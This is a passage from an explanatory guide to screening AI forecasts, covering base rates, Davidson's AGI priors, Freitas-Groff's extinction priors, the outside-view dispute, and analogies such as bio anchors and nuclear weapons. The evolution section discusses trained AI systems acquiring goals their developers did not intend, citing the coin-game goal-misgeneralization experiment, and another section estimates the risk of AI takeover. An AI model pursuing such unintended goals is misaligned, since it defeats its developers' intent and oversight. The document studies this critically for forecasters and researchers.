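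Forecasters can also measure the speed of research directly instead of using the horizon. In November 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and credited AI's help with most of the increase. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But the scenario's figure compares research with and without AI, while METR compared a later period with an earlier one, and Anthropic also had more staff and computing power in the later period. METR's range also ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so progress could be either behind the scenario or ahead of it.

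## Testing the comparison class behind a base rate

Forecasters who have no trend to extend often start from a base rate and adjust it for how the new case differs. In 2019, a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community asked whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium range or longer between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch was in 2017. Only the second remark, though less interesting, leads to a rough probability.

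Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to detect comparison classes in tournament forecasters' written reasoning. The most accurate forecasters used them more often. This finding is a correlation, and most of the questions concerned politics and closed within about a year, but it's a good reason to want a base rate where one is available.

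The difficulty is choosing the class. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives Greece leaving the euro as an example of an event without a reference class, but one could equally say that it has too many. No country has left the euro, so a forecaster who counts euro members gets a frequency of zero. A forecaster who counts currency unions gets a higher figure, because those of Austria-Hungary, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia all broke up. Counting governments that could not repay their foreign creditors would give a third figure. Greece belonged to all three classes, and the data don't show which frequency applies to it.

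Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main accounts of probability, not only those that define probability as frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which frequency should guide the belief.

### Laplace's rule

If an event has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, and a forecaster who stopped there would have to call it impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way out, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years without success, the chance of success next year is then 1/(n + 2), and the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next m years cancels almost everything and leaves (n + 1)/(n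 + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in those m years is therefore

m / (n + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. A forecaster who starts there counts 70 years without AGI by 2026 and calculates the chance of AGI in the next decade as 10/81, or 12%. Another forecaster might start in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers turned to the methods they use now. She counts only 14 years without AGI and gets 10/25, or 40%. The two forecasters use the same rule and agree on the facts, but disagree about which years count as attempts at the same thing.

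The rule is also too optimistic at the start, because it gives even odds of success in the first year. Someone who applied it at Dartmouth would have put the probability of AGI by 1966 at 91%. Seventy years of failure are enough to remove most of that initial optimism, but fourteen are not, which is why the 2012 figure is so high.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) tried to repair the rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He then imagined someone who has been isolated since 1956 and learns each year only how many AI researchers there are, how much computing power they use and that nobody has built AGI. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

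His main change was to replace Laplace's even odds with a much lower chance of success in the first year, 1/N. If the forecaster otherwise keeps Laplace's approach, the chance of success in the next m years becomes

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. For the decade after 2026, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
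|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The choice of starting year, which more than tripled Laplace's answer, hardly matters once N is large. A forecaster who expected a long search learns little from a few decades of failure. If N is 300, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. On Davidson's model, a very low probability today has to come mostly from an initial belief that AGI is extremely hard, rather than from the seventy years of disappointment that some sceptics cite as strong evidence.

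Everything now depends on N, and Davidson used four comparison classes to choose it.

| Comparison class | Chance in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
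| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures had the best data but resembled AGI the least. Davidson considered all four arguments weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His final range was 1/1,000 to 1/100, and his central estimate of 1/300 gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

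Davidson then counted effort instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as one attempt, a fast-growing field makes many attempts each year, and the central estimate rises to 8%. Counting growth in computing power instead raises it to 15%. He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached a combined estimate of 8%. He said he set these weights by intuition. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

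A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, argued that the search for AGI has no clear "first trial", so a probability for it is useless. Davidson's method partly avoids this objection because he can choose N by asking how likely success is within 50 or 100 years of effort, which doesn't require identifying the first attempt. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that the same prior should work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and a cure for ageing. Davidson had used the same idea to argue that N can't be too small, since a method that made ten such technologies likely would predict several transformations every decade.

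The most important limitation, which Davidson built in on purpose, is that the person in isolation knows nothing about what AI can do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The missing evidence now suggests they are too low, since METR's time horizons have grown so fast. A screener can accept 8% as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at AI. If an expert offers it in 2026 as a considered forecast, the screener should ask why the evidence about AI has not changed the number.

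### Freitas-Groff's priors for catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used comparison classes to estimate how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction. For each class, he gathered several estimates of the fifty-year risk and averaged them in two ways.

| Comparison class | What he estimated | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived, more capable species | Share of other species they drive extinct | 6.7% | 0.52% |
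| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction (none has) | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share of cars, drugs and meat with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from reported incidents | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and so on | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
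| All classes, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

(He also looked at governments and corporations, but only to estimate how much of the world's resources AI might come to control.)

He set the weights by judgment, giving the most weight to the species and the next most to the other extinction threats. Across all the classes, the arithmetic and geometric means differ by a factor of more than 100, because large estimates dominate the arithmetic mean while tiny ones pull down the geometric mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%.

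Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He doesn't derive these two endpoints, but the tables show how estimates can differ so much when the same extinctions are averaged over different comparison classes. About half of all large animal species, including mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans arrived, which suggests a risk of 50% if humans are the only species in the class. Humans are also one of eight great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven haven't exterminated any species, so the average for great apes is 6%. The average for the roughly 450 primate species is 0.1%.

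The estimate from inventions also depends on how they are counted. None has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule that gives a risk of 1/(2n + 2) after n harmless inventions. If he sorts threatening inventions into nine broad kinds, the risk from the next one is 5%. If he counts about 80 inventions separately, it is 0.6%. The estimates from AI incidents are weaker still. He fitted several statistical curves to the recorded deaths and extended them to eight billion, but none of the curves passed a test of fit. The geometric mean of the resulting estimates exceeds the arithmetic mean, which can't happen when both use the same numbers, because he replaced zeros with the smallest positive estimate only when calculating the geometric mean.

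Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, but he concludes that history is compatible with a risk in the single digits or low double digits of percent, and that only the fate of large animals after humans arrived supports a much higher risk. Some critics argue that extinction by AI has no usable comparison class.

### Five tests for a comparison class

A screener should first find out whether the forecaster chose the class before knowing what answer it would give. In an online debate, a blogger called taw dismissed predictions of an explosion in machine intelligence because they belong to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", whose success rate he put at 0%. Anyone who picks that class already knows the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superhuman AI, recounts the case in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Starting from 2012 is a milder form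 of the same fault, since forecasters choose that year because of the progress that followed. Screeners can rarely see when a choice was made, but they can ask which classes the forecaster tried and dropped, and ask for a rule that decides which cases belong without mentioning the outcome.

The cases should also arise from a similar process. Yudkowsky compares a good base rate to drawing balls from a barrel that has already yielded many similar ones. A student's last twenty essays meet this standard because the same person wrote them under the same kind of deadline, and the next essay differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Extinctions of large animals came from at least two processes. By Freitas-Groff's figures, humans wiped out 62% to 80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, but 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where people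 had lived far longer. An average across the continents describes neither process, and a forecaster who used it would still have to show that AI could harm people in anything like the way that hunters harmed mammoths. If the cases share only a label, the forecaster is arguing by analogy, and the screener should test the argument as an analogy.

Next, the screener checks that the forecaster counted failures as well as successes. Davidson listed eleven scientific and technological efforts that reached their goals, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out efforts that were abandoned or are still under way, so a reader who took 75 years as typical would be too optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. Davidson lowered his estimates to allow for this bias. Forecasts of human extinction can have the opposite bias, because nobody could have survived to record an extinction. The absence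 of one from the record is therefore partly guaranteed, and a forecaster who relies on it may underestimate the risk.

A short list of cases also rules out little. Freitas-Groff considered nine kinds of threatening invention, none of which caused human extinction, and calculated that if each had carried a 40% chance of doing so, people would still have survived all nine about 1% of the time. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk much above 40% per invention, but weak evidence against a risk of 10%. Counting 80 inventions instead of nine lowers the limit to 5.5%, but only if their risks were independent. Counting the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as two independent cases, for example, would overstate the evidence.

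Finally, the screener repeats the calculation with other classes that a reasonable person could defend. Laplace's rule for AGI fails this test, because people would plan differently for a 12% chance than for a 40% chance. Davidson's version does better. With N between 100 and 1,000, both starting years give between 1% and 8% for the decade after 2026. That range is wide, but it is all far below 50%, so anyone who expects AGI within ten years needs evidence beyond a count of past years.

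When a result does not hold up under a different comparison class, a single average hides the problem. Freitas-Groff's two averages are 3.75% and 0.03%, and a reader shown only one would not suspect the other. The screener should report the whole range, say which class produces each end, and check whether the decision would change within it. A government may not need to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 to decide whether to spend anything on preventing extinction by AI, because even the lower figure means 800,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. Deciding whether to halt AI development does require that choice, and these base rates give no basis for making it.

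In that second situation, the screener gives the base rate little weight and turns to whatever else supports the forecast, such as a model or measurements. If nothing else supports it, she excludes the number. The same rule applies to an activist who says that AI will do to people what people did to the mammoth and to a sceptic who puts AI in the same class as asteroids, who have picked comparison classes from opposite ends of Freitas-Groff's table.

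### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasters often call a prediction from past cases the "outside view" and one from the details of the case at hand the "inside view". The terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who learned the difference while on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in about two more years but took eight. After the team made its forecast, Kahneman asked its curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that many had never finished and that the rest had needed at least seven years. The expert had known this all along, yet had given the same hopeful forecast as everyone else.

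Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the lesson into a procedure. The planner identifies a class of similar finished projects, collects their actual costs or delays, and places the new project within that distribution. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and British guidance on transport projects requires cost adjustments derived from it. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred forecasts for such projects, and none used a comparison class, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013).

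Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) treats the objection that one's own case is unlike any other as uniqueness bias. Planners who believe their project is unique see no point in looking at others, so they repeat the others' mistakes. Past outcomes also reflect surprises that nobody could have listed in advance. A planner who tries to imagine everything that might go wrong with a tunnel will miss something, but the final cost of twenty earlier tunnels includes whatever their planners missed.

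The method has two limits that would apply to AGI. He concedes that a base rate may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes, and that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

This gap is the basis of Yudkowsky's objection. The experiments that favour the outside view involve tasks like Christmas shopping and homework. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Asking "when did I finish last time?" clearly helps with such tasks. Yudkowsky argues that people then use these results to lend credibility to forecasts that have nothing in common with them, and use the phrase "outside view" to declare further argument unnecessary.

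Yudkowsky calls the usual outcome of disputes over comparison classes "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson put AI in a class with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and projected that the next such change would have the economy doubling every week or two. Another writer, taw, chose failed prophecies. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design. Each could defend his own class, but none could refute the others'. Hanson's class also has only four members, so it might not pass the test for enough cases even if its members are relevant.

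Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He sees the two views as ends of a continuum. He cares most about how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, and he urged Yudkowsky to look at the track record of other people who had used the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving". In an earlier exchange, Hanson (2005) proposed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* collecting past predictions of events that the forecaster said were unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that if no comparison class is immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view.

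Hanson's proposal is better than that answer suggests. A class that takes some effort to find can still pass every test above, and this one would show how far to trust people who claim that nothing like their case has happened before. But it would mix failed prophecies with predictions of nuclear weapons, which are hardly the same kind of case. Yudkowsky has a stronger argument about the evidence. The studies in favour of base rates are a comparison class too, made up of short political questions, building projects and homework. A forecast about AGI doesn't closely resemble any of these.

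Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, complains instead that people no longer mean anything definite by "outside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* he lists what he has heard people call an outside view: extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, or finding an idea too strange to believe. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a comparison class, and gives Davidson's report as an example. The credibility of the other uses is undeserved, since the research supports counting similar cases, not a dislike of strange ideas. He would drop the term and have forecasters name their method instead.

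One reviewer of the essay still finds the distinction useful and thinks that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word. Another keeps both terms for the difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. A screener doesn't have to settle this. If an economist says that "on the outside view" AI is unlikely to cause mass unemployment, the screener asks which cases she counted. If she lists earlier technologies and what happened to employment after each, the five tests apply. If she has no list, she has given a subjective probability, which needs other support.

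## Testing an argument from analogy

A forecaster with many similar cases can calculate how often an outcome occurred, but one with a single precedent, such as electricity or the atomic bomb, can only argue that AI resembles it closely enough to turn out the same way. She could have chosen many others. In LawAI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies that people have used for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a pollutant, the new electricity and a weapon of mass destruction. He warns that people who settle on one analogy tend to forget that the others were available.

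Many comparisons only illustrate a forecast. Someone who says that engineers grow an AI system like a plant usually means that nobody writes its behaviour line by line, which is true of neural networks regardless of the comparison. If she adds that AI will therefore spread like a weed, she is using the comparison as evidence. The screener can tell the difference by deleting the comparison and checking whether the reasoning loses a step. If it does, the forecast depends on the analogy. Otherwise, the comparison is an illustration and needs no further test.

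Deleting an illustration is worthwhile anyway, because illustrations can sway people. Maas cites a 2011 study in which some participants read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law enforcement, but the "beast" group leaned more towards it, while the "virus" group leaned more towards measures like those used in public health.

### Hesse and Bartha's test

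An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, to draw a conclusion about another case, called the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an early example. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might also be inhabited.

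Counting similarities is not a reliable way to test an argument from analogy, because some similarities count against the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was the better candidate.

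The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better test in 1966. She listed the features of the source and target in two columns and examined how the features within each column are connected. In the source, the known similarities must be causally related to the inferred feature. The argument fails if the target lacks something essential to that relation. For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. It didn't matter that heat isn't wet, but the theory of fluids relies on the amount of fluid staying constant. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

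In 2010, Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, loosened Hesse's rule to allow the relation to be a mathematical proof or a strong correlation as well as a cause. He asks for a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature, and a reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

To apply the test, the screener writes down the known similarities, the known differences, the inferred feature and the relation that is supposed to carry it over. A difference defeats the argument only if it touches that relation. Maas describes a good example from the debate over publishing AI research that criminals could misuse. Security researchers have long published flaws in software, and this has tended to help defenders. Some people infer that publishing dangerous AI research would help defenders too. The relation is that defenders can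 fix a flaw once they know about it. But AI can also exploit weaknesses in society, such as people's trust in a familiar voice on the phone, and nobody can patch those with a software update. (The US Supreme Court looked for a similar connection in *General Electric v. Joiner*, where experts had reasoned from mice to a man.)

An argument that passes may still give only weak support for its conclusion. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, so he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The encyclopedia distinguishes a conclusion that deserves investigation from one that has a particular probability. A screener can accept an analogy on fairly modest grounds if an AI forecaster uses it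 to argue that an outcome is worth preparing for, but the forecaster needs much stronger grounds to use it to give that outcome a 90% probability.

Four analogies come up constantly in forecasts about AI, and each depends on a different relation.

| Source | Feature inferred for AI | Relation that has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Goals that its developers did not intend | Selecting for results preserves any drive that gets results in the training environment |
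| The human brain | The amount of computation that AGI needs | Computation of a given amount produces intelligence of a given level |
| Electricity | Decades before large productivity gains | Gains come only after users reorganise their work |
| Nuclear weapons | Control through inspection | Builders need a scarce material that inspectors can track |

### Evolution and the goals of trained systems

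Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known version of the evolution argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors pass on their genes. It gave people appetites, such as those for sweet food and sex, that usually helped them do this at the time, but no wish to pass on genes. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives, which satisfy those appetites without helping to pass on genes. AI developers likewise adjust a neural network until its outputs score well, keeping whatever internal drives produce good scores. Once the system has options it lacked in training, it may pursue something its developers never intended.

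The analogy between evolution and AI training depends on a clear claim, that selecting for results preserves unintended drives. Many familiar differences between the two, such as AI's lack of a body and the millions of years evolution took, don't affect whether that claim holds.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope identified a difference that does matter in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). Natural selection shaped the genome, which builds a brain that then learns most of its values during a lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts the connections that produce an AI's behaviour. Pope therefore thinks training is more like a person's learning than like evolution, and people often come to value what they were rewarded for as children. Unlike natural selection, developers can also show a system the equivalent of a contraceptive, see how it reacts and retrain it before release.

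Other critics dispute the example itself. They argue that humans have succeeded at passing on their genes, since there are eight billion of us. Defenders can answer that birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, where people have the most freedom to choose how many children to have.

The best reply to Pope is an experiment on AI, which doesn't rely on the analogy with evolution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, as the evolution argument predicts. But the failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in a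 small share of the training levels, which supports the critics' point about correction.

The analogy is therefore a good reason to investigate whether trained systems have unintended goals. It doesn't show how likely such goals are in a system that developers have tested and corrected many times, or whether the goals would be dangerous. A forecaster who is nearly certain that such a system will have unintended goals, or that those goals would be dangerous, needs evidence from AI systems themselves.

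She should also check for the word "want", which can introduce a second analogy, between AI and people. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) describes work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, who identified eight ways writers describe AI as if it were human and gave advice on avoiding them. The coin experiment passes this check because one can describe its result entirely by where the AI went.

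### The brain and biological anchors

In a 2020 report known as *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast when AGI would arrive. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train an AGI, so she took several guesses from biology. Some started from the computation in a human brain and varied the length of the tasks that the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. The largest, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* examines in detail, was the computation done by all animals from the first neurons to modern humans. She weighted the guesses and projected when developers' effective compute would reach the required amount. Her median was in the early 2050s.

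The case for the analogy is that the brain and a neural network both consist of many simple units that learn by changing their connections. The brain proves that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. If AI improves as developers use more computation, it seems reasonable to expect human-level results when they use about as much as the brain does.

Yudkowsky attacked the relation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The intelligence a system gets from a given amount of power or computation depends on its design, and AI's design differs from the brain's. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computation in 1988 to forecast human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky expected researchers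 to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, so he thought a forecast of the 2050s was too late.

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the report mainly for putting rough bounds on the date. Scott Alexander gave a fuller defence in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then the forecast of the 2050s looked much too late, but he argues that the mistake was in the growth rate and had little to do with the comparison with the brain. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while a later analysis by John Crox, using data from Epoch AI, put the figure at 10.7-fold.

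A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Cotra started from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ calculations to train, and Alexander says AGI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more, or a trillion times as many. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, growing by k orders of magnitude takes k / log₁₀(g) years.

| Computation AGI needs, compared with GPT-3 | Date if g = 3.6 | Date if g = 10.7 |
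|---|---|---|
| A billion times as much | 2036 | 2029 |
| A trillion times as much | 2042 | 2032 |
| A quadrillion times as much | 2047 | 2035 |

Cotra's own dates are later, partly because she didn't assume spending would keep growing at the same pace forever. But in this version, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by three to five years, while the error in the growth rate moves it by ten years in the middle row. When Crox put the new growth figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

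Most of the error in growth came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic efficiency. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI, about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. A critic known as Nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

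Alexander also defends the odder anchors, saying that the highest and lowest roughly cancel and that the result barely changes if one keeps only the human brain anchor with tasks lasting hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this defence because errors cancel only if each guess has some connection to the truth. When that holds, multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two in a random direction typically gives an answer off by a factor of less than five, because the errors partly cancel. But more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematode worms, which has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. The critic sees this as a reason to doubt the method's other numbers too.

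The critic's argument is more convincing, since errors that cancel out don't make either estimate sound. But Alexander is right that events have gone against part of Yudkowsky's case, because growing computation has driven much of AI's progress since 2020. The two writers disagree about whether letting models compute for longer before answering counts as the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected. That progress supports the general link between computation and ability, but it doesn't show that AGI needs as much computation as the brain, and nobody can check that figure until people agree that an AGI exists. A screener in 2020 could have accepted the trend, given the brain estimate little weight and asked for a much wider range of dates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that most forecasters now consider likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought it overconfident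 because it used single values for uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress.

### Electricity and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied in 1990, to argue that AI will bring change slowly. Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Large gains came in the 1920s, after factories had put a motor on each machine, rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work and retrained their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations, laws and habits change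 slowly.

Factories that already had power still waited decades for the gains, so the usual objection, that software reaches its users almost at once, doesn't affect the relation. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about generative AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

A more serious objection is that AI may be able to help redesign an office, which a motor could not do for a factory. AI may also require less redesign. A company doesn't rebuild its accounts department before hiring a new accountant, and an AI agent that could take over the accountant's whole job might fit in as easily. Either possibility would weaken the link between reorganisation and delay.

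Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that some delays have causes outside the technology. A hospital has to show that an AI system is safe, decide who is liable for its mistakes and persuade regulators, and a more capable system doesn't remove any of these steps. This reply is convincing for hospitals but much less so for software companies, which can test new tools on themselves and face few rules about how they write code.

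The analogy to electric motors is therefore good support for a forecast that AI will take many years to raise productivity in regulated industries. It gives little support to a forecast about the whole economy, because industries differ widely in what slows adoption. It is not evidence of how soon capable AI will exist, so a forecaster who cites it to argue that AGI is decades away has confused the spread of a technology with its invention.

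### Nuclear weapons, danger and control

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison indicates how seriously to take the risk, but it isn't offered as evidence for the risk. It would be weak evidence, because nobody has an account of how AI would kill everyone that is as settled as the early physics of nuclear weapons. By 1939, before anyone had built a bomb, physicists knew that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split others, so they could explain how a bomb might work.

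A better argument about danger compares AI development to the race to build the atomic bomb. The United States began its programme for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, and continued after it became clear that Germany had none. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The relation is that people who fear a rival will build something dangerous even when they would prefer that nobody had it. AI companies and governments are in a similar position. The most obvious difference is that AI earns money in peacetime, which makes the relation stronger because a company that stops also loses sales. But this argument supports only the forecast that developers will find it hard to stop, not that what they build will be catastrophic.

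Other people find the nuclear case reassuring. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. One reason is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can track. Similarly, the most advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

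Chips, unlike highly enriched uranium, don't stay a scarce ingredient, which weakens the analogy. The IAEA has long treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software won't reduce that amount. By the figures Alexander uses, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI to a third each year, so a system that had required 10,000 chips would require about 40 after five years. Anyone can also copy a finished model, unlike uranium. Both differences bear directly on the relation that the analogy relies on. A critic quoted in Making Science Public (2024) adds that nuclear-style rules would fail to prevent powerful AI while protecting large companies from competition.

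Supporters of inspection can reply that the most advanced systems still need more chips every year, even as older ones become cheap. By the same figures, the computation available to leading developers has grown 3.6-fold a year. Chip inspections can therefore still be used to slow the leaders, but they will help keep a fixed, dangerous capability out of everyone's hands for only a few years. The screener should ask which goal the forecaster has in mind, because the nuclear precedent supports the first much better than the second. The precedent itself is also less clear than it looks, since many countries gave up the bomb because an ally promised to defend them, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

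### Structured analogies

All four arguments begin with a case the forecaster chose. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong suspect that people usually look for an analogy that supports what they already believe and then stop. They describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. The agency looked for no other comparisons, although Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, a tanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

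Green and Armstrong (2004) propose a procedure for forecasting from analogies in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, lists the possible outcomes and recruits at least five experts. Each expert names as many similar cases as they can, notes how each resembles and differs from the situation, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list. The administrator then uses a rule fixed in advance to turn these answers into a forecast. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, the forecast was the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

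They tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and two countries quarrelling over a dam. They disguised most of the conflicts and dropped answers from experts who recognised the conflict. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
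| Experts who named one case | 38% |
| Experts who named two or more | 56% |
| Experts who named two or more and knew the closest at first hand | 60% |

The method did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. In the dispute over the dam, accuracy rose from 50% to 92%, but for the nurses it fell from 73% to 57%. In 22 forecasts, experts predicted something that their own analogies did not support. They were right 25% of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45% of the time. Neither long experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy.

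These figures come from only eight conflicts, and the 60% is based on 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. The experts who could name several cases may already have been better forecasters, so the method may not explain all of their higher accuracy. It is also not the most accurate method available for conflicts. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, had students act out the parties' roles, and their outcomes were correct 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies.

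Forecasts about AI lack much of what made the method work. Experts with direct or family experience of their closest case were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% for those who knew it only from other people's accounts, and nobody alive today helped to electrify a factory in 1900. The method also relies on ratings of overall similarity, which Hesse and Bartha showed to be a poor guide. A screener who uses it for AI should ask each expert to name the relation that would justify expecting the same outcome, and drop the cases where the expert can't.

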